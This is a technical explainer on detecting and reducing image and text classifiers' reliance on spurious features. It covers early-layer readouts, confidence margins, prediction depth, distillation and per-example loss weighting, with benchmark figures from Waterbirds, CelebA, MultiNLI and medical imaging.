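# Detecting reliance on spurious features with intermediate-layer predictions and per-example loss weights

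## Spurious features, minority groups and why early layers matter

Training a neural network to classify pictures or sentences strengthens any pattern that helps it predict the labels of its training examples, including patterns with no real connection to the label. For example, most photographs of ducks have water in them, so a network can get most of them right from the water alone. The water is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. The shape of the bird does determine the label, so it is a *core feature*. A network that depends on the water will fail on a duck in a meadow, but such pictures are rare, so these failures barely lower its overall test score.

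Some methods try to detect reliance on spurious features from inside the network. A practitioner attaches a small classifier to an early layer, treats some of its predictions as signs of this reliance, and raises or lowers the weights of individual training examples accordingly. The idea that early-layer predictions can reveal this reliance is a hypothesis with decent but indirect support.

### How an average hides a failing group

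Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the standard dataset for demonstrating reliance on spurious features, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds appear in forest; the other 5% of each have the opposite background. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on such data but misclassify every waterbird in a forest and every landbird over water.

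A *group* is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. A landbird over water is a *counterexample* ("bias-conflicting" in papers) because its spurious feature points to the wrong label, while a landbird in a forest is an *aligned example*. A *minority group* is a small group of counterexamples. *Standard training*, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. *Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

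Take 1,000 test images in roughly the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, and an invented classifier:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 723 | 99.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 216 | 98.2% |
| Landbird on water | 38 | 30 | 78.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 12 | 6 | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% |

The average accuracy is 97.5%, but the worst-group accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing. If the classifier got all twelve waterbirds on land wrong, the average would still be 96.9%.

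Real networks do much the same. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) on Waterbirds in the standard way, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It had fitted the counterexamples in the training set without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones. It classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, so a practitioner looking for its training mistakes at that point would have found almost none.

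Papers compute average accuracy on Waterbirds differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Half of the test set consists of counterexamples, because each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their training proportions before averaging, which gave their figure of 97.3%. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023), which proposed early-layer predictions as a warning sign, defines the average as the plain percentage of correct test predictions and reports 75.0% for standard training of a smaller network. Much of the gap between the two figures may come from the difference in averaging.

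### The test beds

Three other datasets often appear alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains celebrity faces labeled blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are the spurious feature because the people who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In CivilComments, the model must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is any mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender.

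| Test bed | Training examples in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds: 3,498 on land, 184 on water; waterbirds: 1,057 on water, 56 on land | 4,795 |
| CelebA | blond: 22,880 women, 1,387 men; not blond: 71,629 women, 66,874 men | 162,770 |
| MultiNLI | without / with negation: contradiction 57,498 / 11,158; entailment 67,376 / 1,521; neutral 66,630 / 1,992 | 206,175 |
| CivilComments | without / with identity mention: not toxic 148,186 / 90,337; toxic 12,731 / 17,784 | 269,038 |

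The totals and smallest groups for the first three come from Sagawa and colleagues. The remaining counts come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Their Waterbirds table swaps land and water throughout, which is corrected here. The supplement of Tiwari and colleagues contains the same error. It also prints 138 for CelebA's blond men, presumably 1,387 with a digit missing, and swaps the training-set shares of blond women (printed as 44.0%) and non-blond women (printed as 14.0%).

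That last error matters because Tiwari and colleagues treat non-blond women as a group in conflict with the spurious feature. At 14% they would be a minority, but they are the largest group in CelebA. Only 24% of the women are blond, so being female does not really predict "blond". Being male strongly predicts "not blond", and blond men are the clear counterexamples. Waterbirds fits the pattern of large aligned groups and small conflicting ones, but other datasets fit it less well. Negation words occur in only 7% of MultiNLI pairs. In CivilComments, comments that mention an identity are roughly twice as likely to be toxic (16% versus 8%), and the harmless comments with such a mention make up a third of the data.

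For text, researchers also train on one dataset and test on another in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, an *out-of-distribution test set*. They use three such pairs:

- **MNLI and HANS.** MNLI is another name for MultiNLI. Heavy word overlap between the two sentences goes with entailment there, and HANS contains many overlapping pairs without entailment.
- **FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric.** FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim. The wording of the claim often gives the answer away, and the symmetric version pairs each claim with evidence both for and against it.
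- **QQP and PAWS.** QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. PAWS has pairs with nearly identical words in a different order, many of which differ in meaning.

### When somebody has labelled the groups

If every training example carries a group label, there is a direct remedy. Group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation"), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

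minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], for (x, y) drawn from group g

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ℓ for the loss on an input x with label y. The algorithm keeps one weight per group. For each example it draws, it multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with a high loss therefore have a growing effect on training until their loss falls.

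With default settings, Group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as standard training. A large network can push the training loss to nearly zero in every group, so the highest group loss, which Group DRO minimizes, is nearly zero too. Group DRO needed either a strong penalty on large parameters or very short training to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With one of these and tuned settings, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for standard training tuned in the same way.

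Simple balancing recovers much of this gain. Idrissi and colleagues discarded training examples until every group was as small as the smallest, and got 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% in their own run of Group DRO. On MultiNLI, Group DRO stayed well ahead, 78.0% to 68.9%. Researchers usually choose a method's settings using held-out examples, called the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy on this set, without group labels, every method they tried lost between 10 and 25 points of worst-group accuracy. Many methods described as training without group labels, including that of Tiwari and colleagues, still use those labels to choose settings.

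### Passing a model's behaviour to a smaller one

Distillation trains a small *student* network to match the outputs of a larger *teacher*. The aim, as *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes it, is to move what a cumbersome model has learned into a convenient one that is cheaper to store and run. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the technique its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The usual loss, in the notation of Tiwari and colleagues, has two parts:

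L = Σ [(1 − λ) · ℓ_ce + λ · ℓ_kd], with ℓ_kd = τ² · KL(y_S, y_T)

The first part, ℓ_ce, is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is high when the student gives the true label a low probability. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, to compare the student's class probabilities with the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The temperature τ divides both networks' raw scores before they become probabilities. Raw scores of 4 and 1 give probabilities of 95% and 5% at τ = 1, but 68% and 32% at τ = 4, so a higher temperature makes differences among the teacher's less likely classes easier to see. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts.

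That balance strongly affects how much the student relies on spurious features. Tiwari and colleagues distilled from a teacher trained with Group DRO, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4%. The student reached 67.9% with λ = 0.5 and 84.9% with λ = 1, which drops the true labels but still left it 6.5 points below the teacher. Presumably the label term leads the student to rely on the background, since that term is standard training on the same skewed data.

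### Reading a layer

Each layer of a network turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list, its *representation* of the input. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced a simple way to inspect these representations in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher records one layer's representation for many inputs and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict something from those numbers alone. Training this classifier doesn't change the network, so the classifier can only use information the layer already holds. Its accuracy measures the *decodability* of whatever it predicts, such as the background in Waterbirds or the colour of an object. When it predicts the class label from an early or middle layer, its prediction is an *early readout*. Alain and Bengio found that classes become steadily easier to separate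 with a linear classifier in deeper layers. An early readout is therefore normally less accurate than the full network, and the methods depend on which examples it gets wrong.

### Simplicity bias

The argument connecting early layers to backgrounds and negation words starts from *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to produce networks that use the simplest predictive feature and neglect the rest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. A feature whose classes can be separated by one straight cut is therefore simpler than one whose classes alternate in several bands.

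Shah and colleagues' best-known experiment stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digits. Shuffling the photographs at random didn't affect their accuracy, but shuffling the digits left them unable to tell the classes apart. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the four networks scored 95.4% when it had only photographs. In another test, Shah and colleagues put a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy beside complex features that were always right. The networks used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95%.

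Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured a feature's ease differently, by how well a linear classifier could decode it from the untrained network. In their images, colour was the most decodable, then shape, then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, training favoured the one that was more decodable at the start, and sometimes made the other less decodable than it was before training. In a separate experiment with strings of binary digits, a small network relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on a hard one that was right 90%.

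Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, which leads researchers to use datasets where they can build the features in by hand. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since proved that a two-layer network under ordinary gradient training learns a simple spurious feature first and exponentially fast, and that this growth suppresses the more complex core feature. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority, even with enough data to learn the core feature on its own. The theorem requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the inputs grow larger. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually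 learns the core feature as well, without forgetting the spurious one.

### Simple, early and spurious

The early-layer methods also assume that spurious features tend to be simple, and that simple features are available in the layers near the input and spread from there through the later ones. Shah and colleagues state the first assumption as a hypothesis. For the second, Tiwari and colleagues cite Hermann and Lampinen, who decoded features only from the upper layers of their networks. Those results show which features the networks favor but not where in the network those features first appear, and later work disagrees on that question.

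Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, begin from the same assumption and then concede that the distinctions between simple and complex, spurious and accurate, and early and late are "substantially more nuanced than a simple one-to-one correspondence". The properties do come apart in practice:

- **Simple without being learned first.** In a toy problem from Idrissi and colleagues, the spurious and core features are equally simple by Shah's measure. The model learns the spurious one much faster because its numbers are four times as large.
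- **Early in training without being early in depth.** LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem concerns time. A two-layer network has hardly any depth to speak of.
- **Spurious without being simple.** In CelebA the core feature is hair colour and the spurious one is gender. It is far from obvious that a network finds gender the easier of the two.
- **Simple without being spurious.** Colour is a simple feature, and for sorting ripe bananas from unripe ones it is also the right one.

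In the banana example, the network should use a feature that can be read from an early layer, so a method that suppresses every such feature would damage it. To avoid this, Tiwari and Shenoy use error on held-out data to set how strongly they suppress early-layer features.

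## Training an early readout and checking what its mistakes reveal

An accurate early readout is weak evidence of reliance on a spurious feature, because an early layer can also hold the right feature. The readout's mistakes are better evidence. A readout that depends on the background in Waterbirds should misclassify landbirds over water as waterbirds with high confidence, because water backgrounds are strongly associated with that label.

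### The procedure

Tiwari and colleagues look for such mistakes in four steps:

1. Train the main network briefly. For their measurement they stopped after one epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
2. Attach a small classifier to an early or middle layer.
3. Train this classifier on the ordinary class labels, without letting its gradient reach the main network. One epoch is enough in their set-up.
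4. Run every training example through the network up to that layer. Record the label that the readout predicts, whether it is wrong, and the confidence margin.

None of these steps needs group labels, although Tiwari and colleagues did use them to choose the layer.

Step 3 blocks the gradient, which would normally flow back from the classifier into all the layers below it and change them too. To do this, the practitioner has the software treat the layer's representation as a list of constants, so that only the classifier's own parameters change. Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, explain that the classifier should learn from features already in the main network, without creating or reinforcing them there. Without the block, the readout's loss would push the early layers to predict the label by themselves, which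 would probably strengthen the simple features the readout is meant to detect.

The size of the readout also matters. Tiwari and colleagues used linear readouts for their measurement, but their full training method uses a block of convolutional layers for images and a two-layer network for text. These larger readouts can detect features that a linear one would miss, so error counts from the two kinds aren't directly comparable, even on the same layer.

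### The confidence margin

The *confidence margin* is the difference between the two highest class probabilities in a prediction:

cm(p) = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest

Suppose a readout on MultiNLI gives a pair of sentences probabilities of 0.70 for contradiction, 0.20 for neutral and 0.10 for entailment. The margin between the top two is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so if the true label is neutral, this is a confident mistake. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would give a margin of 0.05, and a mistake there is close to a guess.

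The margin formula doesn't use the true label, so it can mislead when there are more than two classes. For example, if the true label is entailment and the readout gives probabilities of 0.49 for contradiction, 0.48 for neutral and 0.03 for entailment, the margin is only 0.01 even though the correct label has very little probability. It seems sensible to record the true label's probability too. With only two classes, the problem doesn't arise. Their probabilities are f and 1 − f, so the margin is 2·|f − 0.5| and is small only when both are near 0.5.

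### How many counterexamples the mistakes catch

Tiwari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, for one epoch on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and fitted a linear readout at each layer. They measured *recall*, the share of minority examples that a readout misclassified. On both datasets, recall was about 100% in the early layers but much lower at the final layer, even after a single epoch. This is the main argument for using early layers instead of the approach in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which flags the mistakes in the final output of a briefly trained model. Mistakes on minority examples also had larger margins on average than other mistakes, and the difference was greatest in the earlier layers.

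*Precision*, the share of flagged examples that belong to a minority group, was only about 10–20%. At this precision, a readout must flag 1,200 to 2,400 images, a quarter to a half of the Waterbirds training set, to catch all 240 counterexamples. Picking images at random would give a precision of 5%, so counterexamples are two to four times as common among the flagged images as in the whole training set. A random sample of 50 flagged images would contain five to ten counterexamples on average, which may be enough for a practitioner to notice that the birds are on the wrong background.

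A readout can also reach high recall without using the spurious feature. If it predicted "not blond" for every face in CelebA, it would misclassify all 24,267 blond people, including every blond man, so its recall on blond men would be 100% and its precision 5.7%. A barely trained readout might do something similar, since 85% of the training faces are not blond. On Waterbirds, predicting "landbird" every time would catch the 56 waterbirds on land but none of the 184 landbirds on water, for a recall of only 23%. The near-perfect recall on Waterbirds is therefore much better evidence that early readouts use the background. Anyone repeating the measurement on new data should first calculate the recall from always predicting the majority class.

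The other 960 to 2,160 flags on Waterbirds must be aligned images. Many are probably waterbirds on water. The training method of Tiwari and colleagues gives misclassified images extra weight and all others a weight of 1. After correcting the swapped group names, the average weight was 10.6 for waterbirds on water and 3.2 for landbirds on land. If misclassified images in the two groups received similar weights, waterbirds on water would make up a little over half of the false flags, though they are only 23% of the aligned images. Class imbalance would explain this, since 77% of the training images show landbirds and a weak readout will tend to predict the more common label. The estimate is rough because the weights come from the full method, which has a larger readout, rather than from the one-epoch measurement. Other false flags may be mislabelled images, or images with an ambiguous background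 or a bird that is hard to see.

Sorting the mistakes by margin should move counterexamples towards the top of the list. It is unclear how far, because a difference between two averages doesn't show how much the two sets of margins overlap.

A recent alternative gives a useful comparison. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, takes a fully trained network, blurs each training image, and flags the image if the predicted label changes. The idea is that the network classifies aligned images by a shared rule that survives blurring, but memorises counterexamples one by one, which is more fragile. On Waterbirds this flagged 462 images, 169 of them counterexamples:

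| Rule for flagging Waterbirds images | Flags | Counterexamples caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 4,795 | 240 | 100% | 5% |
| Mistakes of a readout that always predicts "landbird" | 1,113 | 56 | 23% | 5% |
| Mistakes of an early readout (Tiwari and colleagues) | about 1,200–2,400 | nearly all 240 | about 100% | 10–20% |
| Label changes after blurring (Kumar) | 462 | 169 | 70.4% | 36.6% |

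Kumar argues that low precision does little harm, because giving extra weight to an aligned image is less harmful than missing a counterexample. Retraining with Kumar's flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. But Kumar's list has fewer than two false flags for each true one, while an early readout's has four to nine, so applying the argument to an early readout means assuming that much lower precision is also fairly harmless. Kumar's figures also come from a single run on a single dataset.

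### Confidence layer by layer in medical images

Most of the evidence so far concerns birds and celebrities. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, took the idea to medical images, where papers usually call a spurious feature a *shortcut*. They used three training sets:

- **CheXpert:** 2,914 chest X-rays, half of them showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).
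- **ISIC 2017:** 1,120 photographs of skin lesions, half malignant and half benign.
- **SimBA:** computer-generated 3D brain scans, in which a subtle change of shape in one region goes with the disease label.

The researchers added artificial spurious features to the X-rays and skin photographs. One was *diffuse*, with faint random noise over the whole image to imitate the traces left by a particular scanner. The other two were *localised*. They were a small square in a fixed place and a small square that moved from image to image, which stood in for hospital tags and medical devices.

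Boland and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CheXpert, one on the original images and the other on images where an added feature always matched the disease label. They then froze each network and fitted a linear readout at every layer. They measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, which is half the margin between the two class probabilities. They computed this over the whole test set, including correct predictions, so the result is one confidence curve per network, not a list of suspect images.

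The networks trained on altered images were overconfident, meaning more confident than matching networks trained on clean images. The excess was extreme in the earliest layers when the alteration was noise, but became large only in the later layers when it was either kind of square. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise is a low-level feature that needs almost no processing, whereas a network needs several layers to pick out a square. A practitioner who reads only the first few layers could therefore miss a localised spurious feature. Most real projects also have no matching network trained on clean images, and a single confidence curve is hard to interpret without one.

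The signal was noticeably weaker in DenseNet-121. Boland and colleagues hypothesize that the network's larger capacity and the validation data may explain this. In the main experiments, the validation set contained the spurious feature equally often in both classes, and training stopped when the loss on this set stopped improving. A network that began to depend on the feature would have done worse on this set, so training would have ended before the dependence grew strong. When they gave the validation set the same correlation as the training set, DenseNet-121's overconfidence became much more pronounced, which supports the validation data explanation. In practice, stopping training based on balanced validation data can weaken the signal because it reduces the network's reliance on the feature. They didn't test capacity separately, and DenseNet-121 has fewer parameters than ResNet-18, though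 it is far deeper.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with naturally occurring features instead of synthetic squares. They fitted 17 linear readouts to the frozen image network of MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and reports. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a visible drain often goes with the diagnosis. Among X-rays grouped by drain, confidence stayed low until block 13 of 16 and then diverged between the groups. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as the late pattern of a localised feature. The evidence supports that interpretation only weakly, because confidence rose for patients with a pneumothorax whether or not they had a drain, as it would if the later layers simply recognised the disease.

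The curves for differences between two makes of scanner rose early, at block 3, as they did for synthetic noise. But one make had only four positive cases in the test set, and its images also had a letter "R" in the corner, which is a localised feature. The labels were also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues examined five X-rays by eye and found that three showed a drain but were annotated as having none. The evidence for a contrast between diffuse and localised features is strong for synthetic features but weak for natural ones.

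### Using the same readouts to correct a network

Boland and colleagues also used these readouts in a distillation method to reduce reliance on the added feature. A teacher trains on a hand-picked 20% of the images, which are free of the feature, and a student trains on the other 80%, which contain it. Both networks have readouts at several depths. The student's loss has the usual two parts of distillation, but the student matches the teacher at the readouts as well as at the final output. After every epoch, the student's readouts are updated with the rest of the network frozen. The teacher-matching loss is meant to change the student's early layers, and does, whereas a readout used only for diagnosis leaves them unchanged.

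The results below are for CheXpert, with the added feature matching the label in all of the student's training images. The first number in each cell is the gap in detection rate, which is the share of diseased patients the model detects when the feature points to the right label minus the share it detects when the feature points to the wrong one. The second is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

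| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on clean images | 0.13 / 0.71 | 0.02 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Standard, on altered images | 1.00 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Teacher at the final output only | 0.83 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.68 |
| No teacher, readouts pushed towards 50:50 | 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.11 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.67 |
| Teacher at five intermediate layers and the output | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.08 / 0.75 | 0.03 / 0.76 |

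Matching the teacher only at the final output left a large gap in every case. Matching it at five intermediate layers closed most of the gap, and using all 17 was no better overall. Penalising confident predictions at the intermediate readouts, without a teacher, also removed most of the gap. However, the AUC was 5 to 9 points lower than with a teacher, presumably because the penalty discourages easy features without supplying better ones.

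When the added feature matched the label in 95% of training images, the gap for the fixed square was 0.09 with the new method, 0.98 with Group DRO and 0.95 with the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues. The comparison favors the new method, because only that method had a teacher trained on clean images. Boland and colleagues also ran the other methods with recommended settings and did not tune them for these data, although Group DRO depends heavily on tuning.

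The remedy also worked on X-rays from a different hospital, where the students scored an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.74 for a network trained on clean images. A teacher trained on just 56 skin photographs still reduced the gap substantially. On the brain scans, where even the validation data had the spurious correlation, the gap shrank but stayed larger than with clean training. But the student's results worsened noticeably when as few as 5% of the teacher's diseased cases contained the noise or the fixed square, so a practitioner has to know roughly what the spurious feature is to build a clean set for the teacher.

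### Prediction depth as a warning about a whole dataset

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use early layers to judge a dataset as a whole. They rely on *prediction depth*, a measure of how early in the network the prediction for an example settles. At each layer they find the 29 training examples whose representations are closest to that of the new example, and predict its label from theirs. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the predicted label never changes again:

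PD(x) = the smallest k such that f_k(x) = f_i(x) for every later layer i

Here f_k(x) is the nearest-neighbour prediction at layer k. If the predictions for a photograph over five layers are "cow, bird, cow, cow, cow", its prediction depth is 3. Murali and colleagues leave the depth undefined when the vote among the neighbours is nearly tied in one of the last three layers, which can happen while the network is still training.

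A peak at low prediction depths on a task that ought to be hard is a warning sign that the network relies on a spurious feature. Murali and colleagues added a white patch to images of handwritten Japanese characters, in a different position for each of the ten classes. The mean prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and the network trained on these images scored about 8% on the originals. They also combined pneumonia X-rays mostly from one source with healthy X-rays mostly from another. Most predictions then settled within the first four layers of a DenseNet-121, although pneumonia is hard to diagnose even for people. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the predictions highlighted areas outside the lungs.

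A subtler case occurred in a real collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained to detect pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.94 when the diseased patients had chest drains and 0.74 when they didn't. The mean prediction depth was 53.4 for a dataset in which every diseased patient had a drain, and 75.3 for one in which none did. Peaks at layers 4 and 40 were visible after the first epoch and hardly changed afterwards, so the check can take place long before training ends.

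These early peaks seem at odds with the late drain pattern that Pedersen and colleagues report for the same collection. The networks and measures differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they don't establish a depth at which to look for a drain. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) likewise found no single layer responsible for a spurious feature, though earlier blocks usually did more to encode it.

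Low prediction depth only means that a dataset is easy for the network. Handwritten digits with nothing added have a mean depth of 2.2, so someone has to judge separately whether the task should be that easy. Unlike counting a readout's mistakes, though, the measure works even when the training data contain no counterexamples. In the dataset of Japanese characters, the patch always indicated the correct label, so a readout that used it would have made no mistakes to inspect.

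Murali and colleagues also tested when a spurious feature does harm, using images with a spurious top half and a core bottom half. With photographs on top (mean depth 6.8) and clothing below (3.9), a ResNet-18 still scored 99% after they blanked out the top. With digits on top (2.2), it scored 51%, about what guessing would give. A spurious feature that is harder than the core feature did little harm in these tests, and it wouldn't produce an early peak either.

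### Confident early mistakes without a known spurious feature

Early predictions also matter in *early-exit* networks, which can save computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once the classifier there is confident enough. If that classifier is confident but wrong, its mistake becomes the network's final answer.

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, measured how often early layers make confident mistakes in BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. At layers 1 to 3, the predictions stayed mostly near 50:50. At layer 4, about 12% of the examples had a probability above 0.7 for the wrong label, or a margin above 0.4. *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) also reports that early-exit methods for models of this type overestimate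 certainty, so examples exit too soon with wrong labels.

Bajpai and Hanawal weren't looking for a spurious feature, and nobody had planted one. Shared words between question and sentence may mislead the early layers, but a layer could also be confidently wrong because it has seen too little context. Their exit classifiers appear to train together with the main network, so the 12% may not carry over to a readout with a blocked gradient. As a rough guide to scale, suppose 5% of a dataset are counterexamples and a readout flags every one of them with high confidence. If it is also confidently wrong on 12% of the aligned examples, it will produce more than two false flags for each true one, even after the practitioner has discarded all the low-margin mistakes.

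The closest recent work on larger language models trains a probe to predict reliance on irrelevant details directly. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote sets of four physics problems that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the answer. In one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to find an object's kinetic energy, and the laboratory's stated floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres across the four problems. The model answered correctly each time, but its probability for the correct answer fell by a factor of 2.8. In half of 140 such sets, the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65.

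A linear probe on layer 18 of 28 predicted which sets would show such a drop, with an AUC of 0.76. Unlike an early readout, it needed examples already labelled as sensitive or not, and its signal rose only after layer 14. A simple classifier that used the uncertainty of the model's output, without access to its hidden layers, reached 0.73, and Mishra and colleagues judged the two comparable. They didn't test early readouts of the kind used on Waterbirds, but anyone who builds one can easily run the same comparison.

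## Raising the loss on confident early mistakes

An early readout's confident mistakes include a disproportionate number of counterexamples, so training can give those examples more weight. Tiwari and colleagues (2024) do this in DEDIER ("debiased distillation using early readouts"), which trains a small student to match a larger teacher that depends little on the spurious feature. When the readout misclassifies an example, DEDIER multiplies the student's loss on it, by up to 55 on Waterbirds.

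### Why a good teacher is not enough

The student needs help even though its teacher already ignores the background, because the teacher's outputs don't show which feature produced them. For a landbird in a forest, the teacher outputs "landbird", and a student can reproduce that from the trees as easily as from the bird. On Waterbirds this works for 95% of the training images. A student that uses the background has a high loss only on the other 5%, where its outputs differ from the teacher's.

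Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, measured how much a spurious feature can harm a distilled student. Their teachers could recognise 1,000 classes of photograph, and the students had to learn only five kinds of wading bird, such as flamingos and cranes. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some images. Each kind of bird had its own digit in the training set, but the digits were random in the test set. A small ResNet student trained to match only the teacher's outputs scored 90.8% with no digits, 83.9% with digits on half of the images and 45.6% with digits on all of them. The teacher stayed above 97% throughout.

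Matching the teacher's intermediate layers as well helped, as it did for Boland and colleagues on X-rays, but the gain varied widely. When every image had a digit on it, three such methods scored between 52% and 62%. A fourth, SubDistill, finds the part of each teacher layer that matters for the task and matches only that part. It scored 86.4%, but only 58.3% when the teacher was a vision transformer.

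Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) studied the same problem on a larger scale in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* They trained image and text networks in five sizes, using standard training and eight methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features, then distilled larger networks (teachers) into smaller ones (students). The hard tests were the worst group on Waterbirds and CelebA for images, and HANS and PAWS for text. On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points below on the hard tests. Larger teachers didn't reliably help, and students did best with teachers close to their own size. With standard training and the smallest students, replacing a medium teacher with the next size up widened the gap between ordinary and hard tests from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

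Cheng and colleagues also compared each student with a network of the same size that used the same training method without a teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary data but left accuracy on the hard tests almost unchanged. Three changes reduced the average 7.3-point loss:

- better training data, with equally represented groups in the case of images (5.4 points)
- distilling in stages through intermediate sizes (5.9 points)
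- starting the student from some of the teacher's own parameters (6.5 points)

They mainly tested distillation that matches outputs and didn't test DEDIER. Their results are consistent with earlier work. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists five studies in which distillation from a strong teacher harmed minority groups.

### From margin to weight

DEDIER's weight for a training example depends on the readout's predicted label and its confidence margin m:

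w = 1 if the readout is right

w = exp(β · m^α) if the readout is wrong

The number β sets the largest possible weight, exp(β), which a mistake gets when its margin is 1. The exponent α sets how much the margin matters. A margin lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a small power brings it close to 1. With α = 0.05 and β = 4, a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.1^0.05 ≈ 0.89, and the weight is exp(4 × 0.89), or about 35.

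The table gives the weights for the settings that Tiwari and colleagues chose on each dataset, followed by a more gradual setting for comparison:

| Setting | m = 0.01 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (α = 0.05, β = 4) | 24 | 35 | 48 | 55 |
| CelebA (α = 0.1, β = 3.5) | 9 | 16 | 26 | 33 |
| CivilComments (α = 0.05, β = 3) | 11 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| MultiNLI (α = 0.2, β = 3) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 14 | 20 |
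| For comparison (α = 0.5, β = 4) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 17 | 55 |

On Waterbirds, the weight depends more on whether the readout is wrong than on how confident it is. If the readout gives the wrong label a probability of 50.5%, the margin is 0.01 and the image gets a weight of 24. If that probability drops to 49.5%, the readout is right and the weight is 1. Among mistakes, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the weight by only about a third. With the MultiNLI setting, the weight depends more on the margin, and the same increase doubles it.

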